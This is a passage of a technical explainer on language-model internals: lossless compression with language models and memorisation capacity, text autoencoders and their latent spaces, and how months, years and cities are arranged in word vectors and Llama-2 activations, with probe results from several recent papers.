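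Correcting and separating the boxes, without changing the rest of the plan, raised the share of correct pictures from 75.0% to 85.7%. Swapping the boxes lowered it to 47.7%, but raised the score on a common automatic measure that uses a vision model to check whether the relation holds. The evidence that the planner causes errors is strong for GoT-R1-1B, but this model was trained to follow explicit plans, which many diffusion models don't have.

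The denoisers in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 2.1 may be able to draw an arrangement that they don't produce from the prompt alone. In *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*, Yiflach, Atzmon and Chechik (2025) trained a classifier to recognise spatial relations from the cross-attention maps of two objects. During generation, they adjusted the noisy latents until the classifier detected the requested relation. Accuracy on GenEval's position prompts rose from 20% to 61% for FLUX.1-dev and from 7% to 54% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, without any change to the models' weights.

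This doesn't rule out the text encoder as a source of the failure, because a separate program extracted the relation from the prompt and gave it to the classifier. An earlier version of the classifier is more informative, because it learned to detect traces of the relation word in the attention maps instead of the layout. When a picture of a dog to the left of a cat was processed with a prompt that wrongly used "above", it classified the relation as "above". Yiflach and colleagues fixed this by training the classifier on pictures paired with both correct and incorrect prompts. The traces show that information about the relation word can reach the objects' attention maps without determining where the objects are, so at least some of the failure must occur inside the denoiser.

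## Two kinds of text compression: prediction and text autoencoders

An image generator uses text only as instructions, while a language model also produces it. A model that predicts text well can be used to store it in fewer bits without losing any of it, and this kind of compression has little to do with latent spaces. Text autoencoders instead turn a passage into latents and back, much as SD-VAE does with an image.

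### From good predictions to short files

Suppose a language model has processed "A dog is standing in a" and gives "field" a probability of 0.5. A program that has to record the next token can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. The ideal code length for a token with probability p is

−log₂ p bits

"Field" therefore takes 1 bit to encode. A token with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes 6.64. Without a model, recording one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits.

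No file can contain 0.15 of a bit, so arithmetic coding turns the whole text into a single number between 0 and 1. For each token, the program divides the current interval among all possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the actual token's part. If "field" has a probability of 0.5 and is assigned the lower half, the interval from 0 to 0.5 remains. If a full stop follows, also with a probability of 0.5, and is again assigned the lower half, the interval from 0 to 0.25 remains. Every binary fraction that begins with 0.00 lies in that interval, so two bits are enough to record both tokens. To recover the text, a second program runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way and checks which part contains the number.

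For a text of n tokens, x_1 to x_n, the total length is

L = −Σ_i log₂ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

plus a bit or two for the text as a whole. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that this sum is the model's cross-entropy on the text, so the size of the file depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions. Cross-entropy is also the loss that language models minimise in training. Researchers can therefore work out a model's compression rate from its loss without running an encoder, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) explains. The idea is much older than today's models. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) cites a discussion of it by Cleary and Witten from 1984.

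*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 (general purpose) | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
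| PNG (images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC (audio) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small language model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla on images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%, which don't match its table of results.

Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed pictures better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. It processed the data in chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed better as each chunk went on, so it was picking up the regularities of each picture or recording from the bytes it had already processed. The small model, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the pictures.

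These percentages leave out the model, which the second program needs to recover the data. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Counting the model raises the compressed size of the text from 8.3% to about 14,000% of the original. Delétang and colleagues estimate that such a model would save space only on terabytes of data or more.

The equivalence also works in reverse, so any compressor can generate data. If appending a byte to a file makes the gzip version only slightly longer, gzip in effect gives that byte a high probability. Delétang and colleagues used gzip and Chinchilla to fill in the right half of images, row by row. Neither result was coherent, though Chinchilla's was much less noisy. They warn that good compression doesn't guarantee good samples, because small errors accumulate as the output gets longer.

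### Activations larger than the text

None of this requires the model to compress the text into a short internal code. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits. Identifying a token takes 17 bits, so the activation has room to specify almost 4,000 tokens exactly, though it may contain much less information than that.

An ordinary language model also has no bottleneck like SD-VAE's, because each position can use the activations of all earlier ones. A layer may discard unneeded information, but the size of the activations doesn't force it to.

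Arithmetic coding with a language model saves space because the model's weights contain regularities of English. The file only has to record what the model couldn't predict. Training compresses the training corpus, and the weights are far too small to hold all of it.

### How much the weights can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits of training data a model can hold. A correct answer to "What is 2 to the power of 100?" could come from memory or from arithmetic, so they first removed everything a model could learn as a general rule. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a token carries exactly 11 bits and a sequence 704. For N sequences,

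memorised bits = 704 × N − L

where L is the length of the data when the trained model compresses it. Small datasets fitted completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the additional precision didn't hold any data.

Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, and found at least 2.00 bits per parameter for one of them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues and found only 0.78. All of these are lower bounds, because training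 may not find the best way to use the weights. The figures also depend on the amount of training. The models trained on made-up facts stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 repetitions of each fact, but only 1 bit after 100.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest model that can memorise a set of random facts such as "Paris, capital of, France". From 45 to 49,920 facts, the width the model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which suggests that capacity rises much faster than the number of parameters. However, the parameter count leaves out the table that holds a vector for every entity and relation, which grew with the number of facts. Random facts can't be compressed below their information content, and the few remaining weights couldn't hold all of it, so most of the information must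 be in the table. The result shows that a narrow network can look up a great many facts, but it doesn't refute a roughly fixed number of bits per parameter for the whole model.

With real text, a model can also save space by learning patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text and found that the models memorised individual passages until the dataset reached their capacity. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached that size and improved quickly beyond it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

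### Is a language model a blurry JPEG?

These measurements make it possible to test Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the Web. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is one bit for every 520 tokens, or roughly one per page. At the lowest estimate, 0.78 bits per parameter, it is one bit for every 2,400 tokens. The experiments used models of at most 20 million parameters, so applying their results to a model 400 times larger is a guess. But the capacity would have to be hundreds of times higher than estimated for the model to hold even one bit per token.

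A language model's weights, like a JPEG file, hold far less data than the original, and the output is often an approximation. But a JPEG file keeps a rough record of every part of its picture, while the weights are too small to keep even a rough record of every page of the training text. They have room for patterns that many pages share and for passages that the training data repeats often, so the loss is very uneven. A model may reproduce a famous speech word for word and contain nothing specific to an obscure blog post.

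A JPEG viewer gets the particular content of a picture from its file, whereas a language model can produce a passage it never stored. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether they completed the passages exactly. Models trained on very small datasets completed every passage. Those trained on the largest dataset completed training passages about as often as passages outside the training set. The data contained no duplicates, so these completions came from general patterns rather than memory.

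The comparison also fails because the lost information can be restored. With arithmetic coding, the same weights can help recover any text exactly if a file stores the information that the predictions don't provide.

### Three text autoencoders

Several groups have nevertheless built autoencoders that pass text through a bottleneck. Diffusion models work most easily on a fixed-size grid of continuous numbers, like the one an image autoencoder produces, and ordinary text doesn't come in that form. With suitable text latents, a generator could determine the content of a whole passage before a decoder produces the exact words.

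In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) turned a single small language model into an autoencoder called LLMAE. They add 256 extra tokens after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. The latents are a middle layer's activations at these extra tokens, and the later layers must reconstruct the text from the latents alone. The choice of layer matters a great deal. In an early version based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, the model reproduced 92.8% of documents word for word with the latents at layer 15, but only 9.4% at layer 19 and none at layer 3.

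DiLaDiff, by Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues (2026), adds latents to a masked diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time. The model chooses each of these words separately, so it might fill in "A ___ is ___" with "dog" from one sensible sentence and "purring" from another. The latents give all the blanks the same information about the passage, so the words are more likely to fit together.

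Cola DLM, described in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), generates text by producing latents for 16 tokens at a time and then decoding them. In the main version, each token has its own latent of 16 numbers.

| System | Tokens per latent vector | Recovery | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMAE, Qwen version | 4 | 97.4% of documents word for word | 99.9% word similarity at noise of 1.0, 26% at 2.0 |
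| DiLaDiff | 2 | 69.4% of tokens | Meaning drifts gradually |
| Cola DLM | 1 | Nearly all tokens | About 92% accuracy at step 250 of the noise schedule |

The recovery figures aren't directly comparable. LLMAE's score counts a document as a failure if even one character is wrong, while DiLaDiff's is the percentage of tokens recovered. Even without latents, DiLaDiff's underlying masked diffusion model recovers 45.2% of tokens from the unmasked words.

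A text autoencoder can reduce the number of vectors while increasing the number of bits. LLMAE replaces 1,024 tokens with 256 latents of 896 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the latents take about 3.7 million bits, while the tokens take about 17,400. The sequence is four times shorter but needs about 200 times more storage. Cola DLM's latents similarly use 256 bits for a 17-bit token. SD-VAE's latents, by contrast, take less storage than the original image.

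This surplus helps to explain why LLMAE tolerates noise. Its latent values have a standard deviation of about 1, so noise of 1.0 is as large as their normal variation, yet the decoded text hardly changes. LLMAE uses so many numbers for so few tokens that the decoder still works when those numbers lose a lot of precision.

To shorten the code further, Pathak and colleagues trained LLMAE with 64 latents instead of 256, but it reproduced no documents exactly and drifted into unrelated text. When they trained a second network to compress the original model's 256 latents into 64, 34.2% of documents were reproduced exactly, and only about 1.2% of words needed correcting. So 64 latents can hold almost all of the text, but training the model with 64 from the start did not produce a good encoding.

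Cola DLM had a different problem with shorter codes. In a test with two tokens per latent, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 15.9 to 9.1. Almost all of the drop came from prompts with an odd number of tokens, where the last latent encoded only one token and the score fell to 0.3. On even-length prompts, the shorter code scored slightly higher than the original (18.1 against 17.3).

### Halfway between two texts

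If latents were arranged by meaning, the point halfway between two texts might decode into something between their meanings. Pathak and colleagues tested this by decoding the average of two texts' latents. For two similar sentences, one about a tabby cat on a windowsill and one about a golden retriever, the midpoint produced a "tired golden cat" with a cup of coffee from one sentence and a novel from the other. The result reads well, but it combines details from the two sentences rather than averaging their meanings, which might have produced a pet of no particular kind.

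Two opposing claims about bike lanes show the difference more clearly. One text was an argument for expanding the city's lanes because safer streets reduce injuries, and the other was an argument for removing them because narrower roads slow emergency vehicles. The midpoint decoded to an argument for expanding them because "safer roads slow emergency injuries". An average of the two positions might have been a compromise, such as keeping the existing lanes. The decoder instead combined phrases from both texts and lost the reasoning.

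Pathak and colleagues conclude that midpoints between two texts often decode into recognisable, locally coherent text but usually not into a meaningful average. Their evidence is six pairs of texts, most of which share a sentence structure and many words. It isn't surprising that the midpoint has a word that both texts have in the same place. The midpoint of a legal memorandum and a fairy tale, which share almost nothing, was a jumble of fragments from both.

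This is compatible with near-perfect recovery. Let f be an encoder and g a decoder that recovers every text x exactly:

g(f(x)) = x

Any reversible function h can rearrange the latent space, for instance by swapping the latents of a cat story and a tax form. An encoder that applies f and then h, paired with a decoder that reverses h and then applies g, also recovers every text exactly. Exact recovery requires only that different texts have different latents, however much h changes the distances between them.

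Real networks can't learn every possible arrangement of latents, and noise tolerance restricts the arrangement further, because all points close to a text's latents must decode into the same text. This makes the space smooth around each text but doesn't constrain the points halfway between two texts. LLMAE's latents, for example, still decode correctly under heavy noise, but the midpoints between them decode into text that mixes phrases.

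### Better recovery and worse writing

The layout of the latents matters much more for a generator, which has to produce new latents. Lemercier and colleagues trained several versions of DiLaDiff's autoencoder, varying the amount of noise and masking used to regularise the latents. They scored the generated text with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts resembles human writing (1 is the best score).

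| Autoencoder, two tokens per latent | Tokens recovered | MAUVE of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen version | 69.4% | 0.82 |
| Milder noise and masking | 75.2% | 0.71 |
| Weakest noise and masking | 81.1% | 0.24 |
| Latents withheld from the decoder less often | 92.2% | 0.21 |

The version of DiLaDiff that recovered the most tokens produced the worst text. Its decoder worked well on latents from real texts, but the diffusion model couldn't learn to produce such latents. The same conflict between accurate reconstruction and easy generation appears in image autoencoders. In the chosen version, adding noise to the latents gradually changed the meaning of the decoded text, and Lemercier and colleagues noticed that synonyms replaced some of the words. This suggests that texts with similar meanings are close together in the latent space, at least over short distances.

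Guo and colleagues found that Cola DLM also benefits from training its autoencoder to predict some tokens that were hidden from it, in addition to recovering the text. Predicting these tokens requires information about how words fit their context. The added objective improved results on all three test benchmarks when the autoencoder and generator continued to train together.

They also argue that Cola DLM's latents hold the overall meaning of a passage, because the best amount of training noise increased with the number of values per latent. This evidence is weaker, because representation autoencoders for images also need more noise when each token has more values, and the same could happen in Cola DLM if each latent described only its own token.

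A generator that works on latents can write reasonably well but be poor at predictive compression. In one sample, the text continued "Mira stood at the bow", and Guo and colleagues estimated the probability that Cola DLM gave to "at". Their estimate corresponds to a code length of about 20 bits, more than the 17 bits needed to identify a token without any model. The true length may be shorter, because the calculation only gives an upper bound. The model generated "on" instead, which is a sensible preposition. When they changed the autoencoder to make the distribution of latents flatter, the code length fell to about 8 bits, but the model generated a comma. The generator can write a sensible sentence by producing latents that decode into any suitable word, but a short code requires it to give high probability to the latents of the word that actually came next.

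## Months, years and cities in language-model representations

The activations of ordinary language models put some groups of words in a recognisable order, unlike the latents of text autoencoders, which can preserve every word of a passage even though the distances between them mean little. Months lie on a circle in calendar order, years form a curved line with two ends, and a linear probe can estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activations at its name. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar sparse-autoencoder features, without specifying a shape in advance.

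The order of months, years and cities in a language model's representations might come from something like an internal calendar and map, or from the words that tend to appear near each name. Text about Lyon and text about Marseille, for example, share a lot of vocabulary.

### Reading coordinates from place names

The best-known evidence for a map comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of places, people, artworks and news stories through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. For every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict coordinates or a date, then tested it on names left out of its training.

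They scored the probes by R², which compares a probe's squared error with that of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

| Names | Number | R², Llama-2 7B | R², Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
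| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes barely helped, raising the largest model's world score from 0.91 to 0.93.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that their probe could score well even if the model had only a separate direction for each country. The probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude from its training labels, rather than from the model, and put every French town in the middle of France.

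Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe by leaving out one country at a time during training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Leaving countries out raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16 for the largest model, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probes generally put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, because a hierarchy of larger regions could produce the same result.

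### How word counts produce a circle

The same shapes appear in systems much simpler than Llama-2. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found them in static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Their paper, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, also explains mathematically why the shapes appear.

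They start from a table with a row and a column for every word:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i and P_j are the frequencies of each word on its own. The entry is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often.

An eigenvector of this table is a pattern of values, one for each word, that keeps its shape when multiplied by the table and changes only in size. The eigenvalue is the factor by which it changes. Embedding methods such as word2vec approximately learn the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. Value μ in the vector for word i is

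w_iμ = φ_iμ √|λ_μ|

where φ_iμ is the word's value in pattern μ and λ_μ is the eigenvalue. This is lossy compression. For their vocabulary of 25,000 words, the table has 625 million entries, and a vector of 1,000 numbers per word can keep only the strongest patterns.

How often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the time between them. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount barely changes how often they occur together.

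Four seasons are enough to see how the symmetry leads to a circle. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its two neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for winter, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for spring, −0.9 for summer and 0 for autumn. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.9, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The table has four such patterns, and scaling each to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the seasons' coordinates.

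| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.27 | −0.27 |

The pattern with eigenvalue 1.9 has the same value for every season, so subtracting the average removes it. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 are a cosine wave and a sine wave with one cycle per year, sampled four times. Together they place the seasons in order on a circle of radius √(2/4) × √0.9 ≈ 0.67. Their eigenvalues must be equal because the sine wave is the cosine wave shifted by one season, and shifting everything by one season doesn't change the table. The last pattern raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle.

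With twelve months, the calculation gives more waves, and the slowest ones have the largest eigenvalues. The predicted curves closely match those in both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their overall scale, because real tables also have negative eigenvalues and its simplest version assumes there are none.

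"May" doesn't fit the circle of word vectors well because it is also a verb. In Gemma, the prompt "The month of the year is May" makes the meaning clear, and the distortion fades over successive layers. A static embedding can't be corrected this way because it gives "May" the same vector in every context.

Years don't repeat, so their waves don't have to complete whole cycles. The slowest wave rises from 1700 to 2020 and the next one turns back halfway. Together they produce an open curve, and faster waves add ripples to it. The curve for Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because many articles discuss those years.

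The waves also allow a linear probe to recover a date, because a weighted sum of enough sine and cosine waves approximates a straight line. Fitting the probe finds those weights. Karkada and colleagues proved that, with r components, the squared error of the best linear probe shrinks at least as fast as roughly 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. Halving this bound takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

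The 48 contiguous US states don't lie on a regular grid, so their wave patterns have no simple formula. Karkada and colleagues instead calculated the patterns numerically, assuming that states occur together less often the further apart they are. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the country, as do the strongest ones in word vectors and in Gemma. The researchers excluded Gemma's strongest pattern, which mainly distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia.

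### Why the circle survives without the month pairs

If the circle came only from how often months occur with each other, erasing those figures should destroy it. The paper's abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but Karkada and colleagues instead set the month-to-month entries in the table to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed a vector of 1,000 numbers for each word. The months (excluding May, which was left out of the analysis) still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the entries' values before they were erased.

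The explanation is that months aren't the only seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year that a passage is about:

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i))

Each word i has a season t_i, and g is largest when the passage is about that season. Averaged over the year, the chance that two words appear together depends only on the time between their seasons. The hidden variable therefore produces the symmetry that the earlier calculation assumed.

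The entries for pairs of months make up 144 of the table's 625 million. As the number of seasonal words grows, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves also grow, and changing those 144 entries matters less. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The vectors can fill in the missing month pairs only because they are compressed. With only 1,000 numbers per word, they have to encode patterns that many words share, and those patterns supply the missing values. If they had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the table in full, including the zeros.

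A similar explanation covers the most famous property of word vectors, analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Here the hidden variables have two values instead of a cycle. Suppose one number in each vector is +1 for male and −1 for female, and another is +1 for royal and −1 for not royal:

king − man + woman = (1, 1) − (1, −1) + (−1, −1) = (−1, 1) = queen

The four words in the analogy form a parallelogram. Karkada and colleagues point out that such analogies still hold when researchers remove every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". Many other words differ by gender or royalty, so the pattern doesn't depend on one pair. In a combined model, the time of year and the two-valued attributes each add a separate term to the logarithm of co-occurrence. The circle and the parallelograms then occupy different dimensions and don't interfere with each other.

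### The same probes on fixed word vectors

Since static embeddings contain this much structure, they make a good baseline for claims about language models. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's tests of world places and historical figures with word vectors in place of Llama-2's activations. Each vector has 300 numbers, and a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so "Lake Victoria" is halfway between "lake" and "Victoria". This procedure ignores context and word order.

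The three sets of word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on place coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. The three sizes of Llama-2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, reached 0.88 to 0.91 on place coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 on year of death. The language models are clearly better, but the word vectors achieve more than half of their score on places without running a network over the name.

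Barenholtz also looked for words whose vectors are similar to those of place names in one part of the world. The vectors for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred" are closer to those of places in the east, while those for "ucla" and "purdue" are closer to those of places in the west. A probe can combine many such clues to estimate longitude, although none of these words refers to longitude.

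To find the source of the language models' advantage, he separated coarse sorting from finer order. He measured the finer order by subtracting each country's average from both the predicted and true coordinates, then calculating the correlation, r, between what remained. Predictions based only on the country would give a correlation of 0. He did the same for years of death within centuries.

| Source of the prediction | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Within countries, r | Year of death, R² | Within centuries, r |
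|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True country or century only | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Guessing a town's location from its true country alone is more accurate than Llama-2, so a high R² on the world map requires very little knowledge of where towns are within a country. Year of death is an even weaker test of fine order, because the dates span almost 2,800 years and nearly all the variation is between centuries. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage is mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

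A probe trained on the whole world may understate what Llama-2 contains about location within countries. Its accuracy depends mostly on getting the country right, so weaker signals about position within a country add little. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that linearly predicted the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the within-country correlation rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing what the word vectors could also predict lowered these figures only to 0.46 and 0.39, so Llama-2 contains some information about location within countries that these word vectors lack.

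The original probes trained only on US places scored 0.80 to 0.86. Barenholtz didn't reanalyse them, but knowing the state could account for much of that score, as knowing the country does on the world map. In New York City, where such labels help less and many of the places are obscure, the best score was 0.36.

### Unseen continents and named entities

When Barenholtz left each of five continents out of the probe's training in turn, every method did worse than guessing the average, although a map should also help with unseen regions. For Llama-2 7B, R² fell from 0.89 on both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas left out, its median longitude error was over 150 degrees. Results for historical figures from unseen periods were a little better, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and −0.11 for GloVe.

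This shows that the probes don't extrapolate, but it isn't decisive evidence against a map. If a model stores position as waves, as the symmetry theory predicts, a linear probe has to combine them into a straight line. A combination that fits Europe, Asia and Africa can bend sharply away from that line over the Atlantic, even if the waves are accurate. The probes did better when single countries were left out, which was an easier test because they were still trained on the neighbouring countries.

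Averaged word vectors also can't distinguish places or people that share a name, so Barenholtz tested Wikipedia2Vec as well. It gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to it and the articles linked with it. These vectors reached an R² of 0.79 on both coordinates, close to Pythia's 0.77 and 0.81 but below Llama-2's 0.89 and 0.90 on the same places. On year of death they scored 0.80, almost the same as Llama-2's 0.82.

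The entity vectors match Pythia on coordinates, as Barenholtz says, but only in R². Their median error was 2,448 kilometres, compared with 1,192 for Pythia and 758 for Llama-2. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia can be much more precise for a typical place and still score the same. Barenholtz acknowledges that the entity vectors also have two advantages. Each vector is already matched to the place or person that the name refers to, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, as does the list of places.

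### A map, or a record of which words occur together

The symmetry theory partly reconciles these two readings. Writers mention nearby places together because those places share weather, trade and history, so a good enough record of which words occur together will have some of the structure of a map. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) had already suggested in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* that models could learn geography this way, though they found only limited geographic information in the models of the time.

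A record of word associations should work best for large groups with their own vocabulary, such as countries, while a map should also give the order of towns within a country and the position of an unfamiliar region. Current evidence on activations is closer to a record of word associations, with some additional detail in Llama-2. Newer models show a similar pattern in their answers. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, tested 14 language models on tasks with GPS coordinates and found that they performed well at the level of countries but poorly at locating cities.

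How a model receives locations may also matter. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared coordinates written as text with continuous location vectors in two cities. Models could recall places from their training data using text coordinates, but continuous vectors improved their descriptions of areas withheld from training.

A probe may decode a city's position from a model that never uses that information, and static vectors show that accurate decoding doesn't require a model of the world. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location or date conflicts with the associations their names carry. If a story moves Paris to the coast of Chile, for example, a probe that depends on fixed associations should still place it in France.

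Editing a model's internal representations gives more direct evidence that the model uses them. *More than Correlation* (2023) edited the representations of place in DeBERTa, an earlier language model, and found that its output changed accordingly. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in Llama-2 7B whose activity follows the release dates of artworks. Fixing this unit at different values changed the decade the model predicted after a prompt saying that a work "was written in 19". These results show that some spatial and temporal information affects the output, but not that the model uses anything like a full map in its calculations.

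### Computing with the circle

Calendar questions test calculation better because each has a definite answer. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, while Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, although it also represents weekdays and months in circles, so a model that has these circles can't necessarily use them.

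In Mistral and Llama, researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer's activation. The circle therefore encodes the starting day in a form the models use.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating six steps round a circle of months. The addition takes place around layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, where their probes couldn't reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

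To test this, they took the part of the activation that holds the result of a month question and copied it into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or the same number plus 100. It never answered with a month. When they copied in the other direction, from "6+8=" to a month question, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. The same 28 units help to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These units also use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a year of 12 months.

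The two results are compatible, because moving the starting day on its circle changes one of the numbers the model adds, however it adds them. But the shape of the input circle alone would have suggested the wrong algorithm.

Researchers also disagree about what the space between the days represents. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday and "very early" moved it towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw the same small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but phrases about weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

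They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway towards that of a neighbouring day, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size along a separate direction outside the circle, which represents early and late, changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day along this separate direction, not as points between the weekdays on the circle.

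With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations mostly moved inwards from one of the days towards the centre, not along the circle, so points between two days did not represent uncertainty either. In excerpts from web pages, the days formed seven separate clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that the surrounding text gave to all of them. Days may be especially likely to behave like separate points because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous quantities such as colour do the same.

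## Human categories and language-model clusters compared

Everyday categories such as birds and clothing are looser than the days of the week, which form a closed list in an agreed order. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and a dress a better example of clothing than a bandaid. Psychologists call this typicality. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch measured it by asking people how well each item represented its category. She proposed that people organise categories around a most typical member, or prototype.

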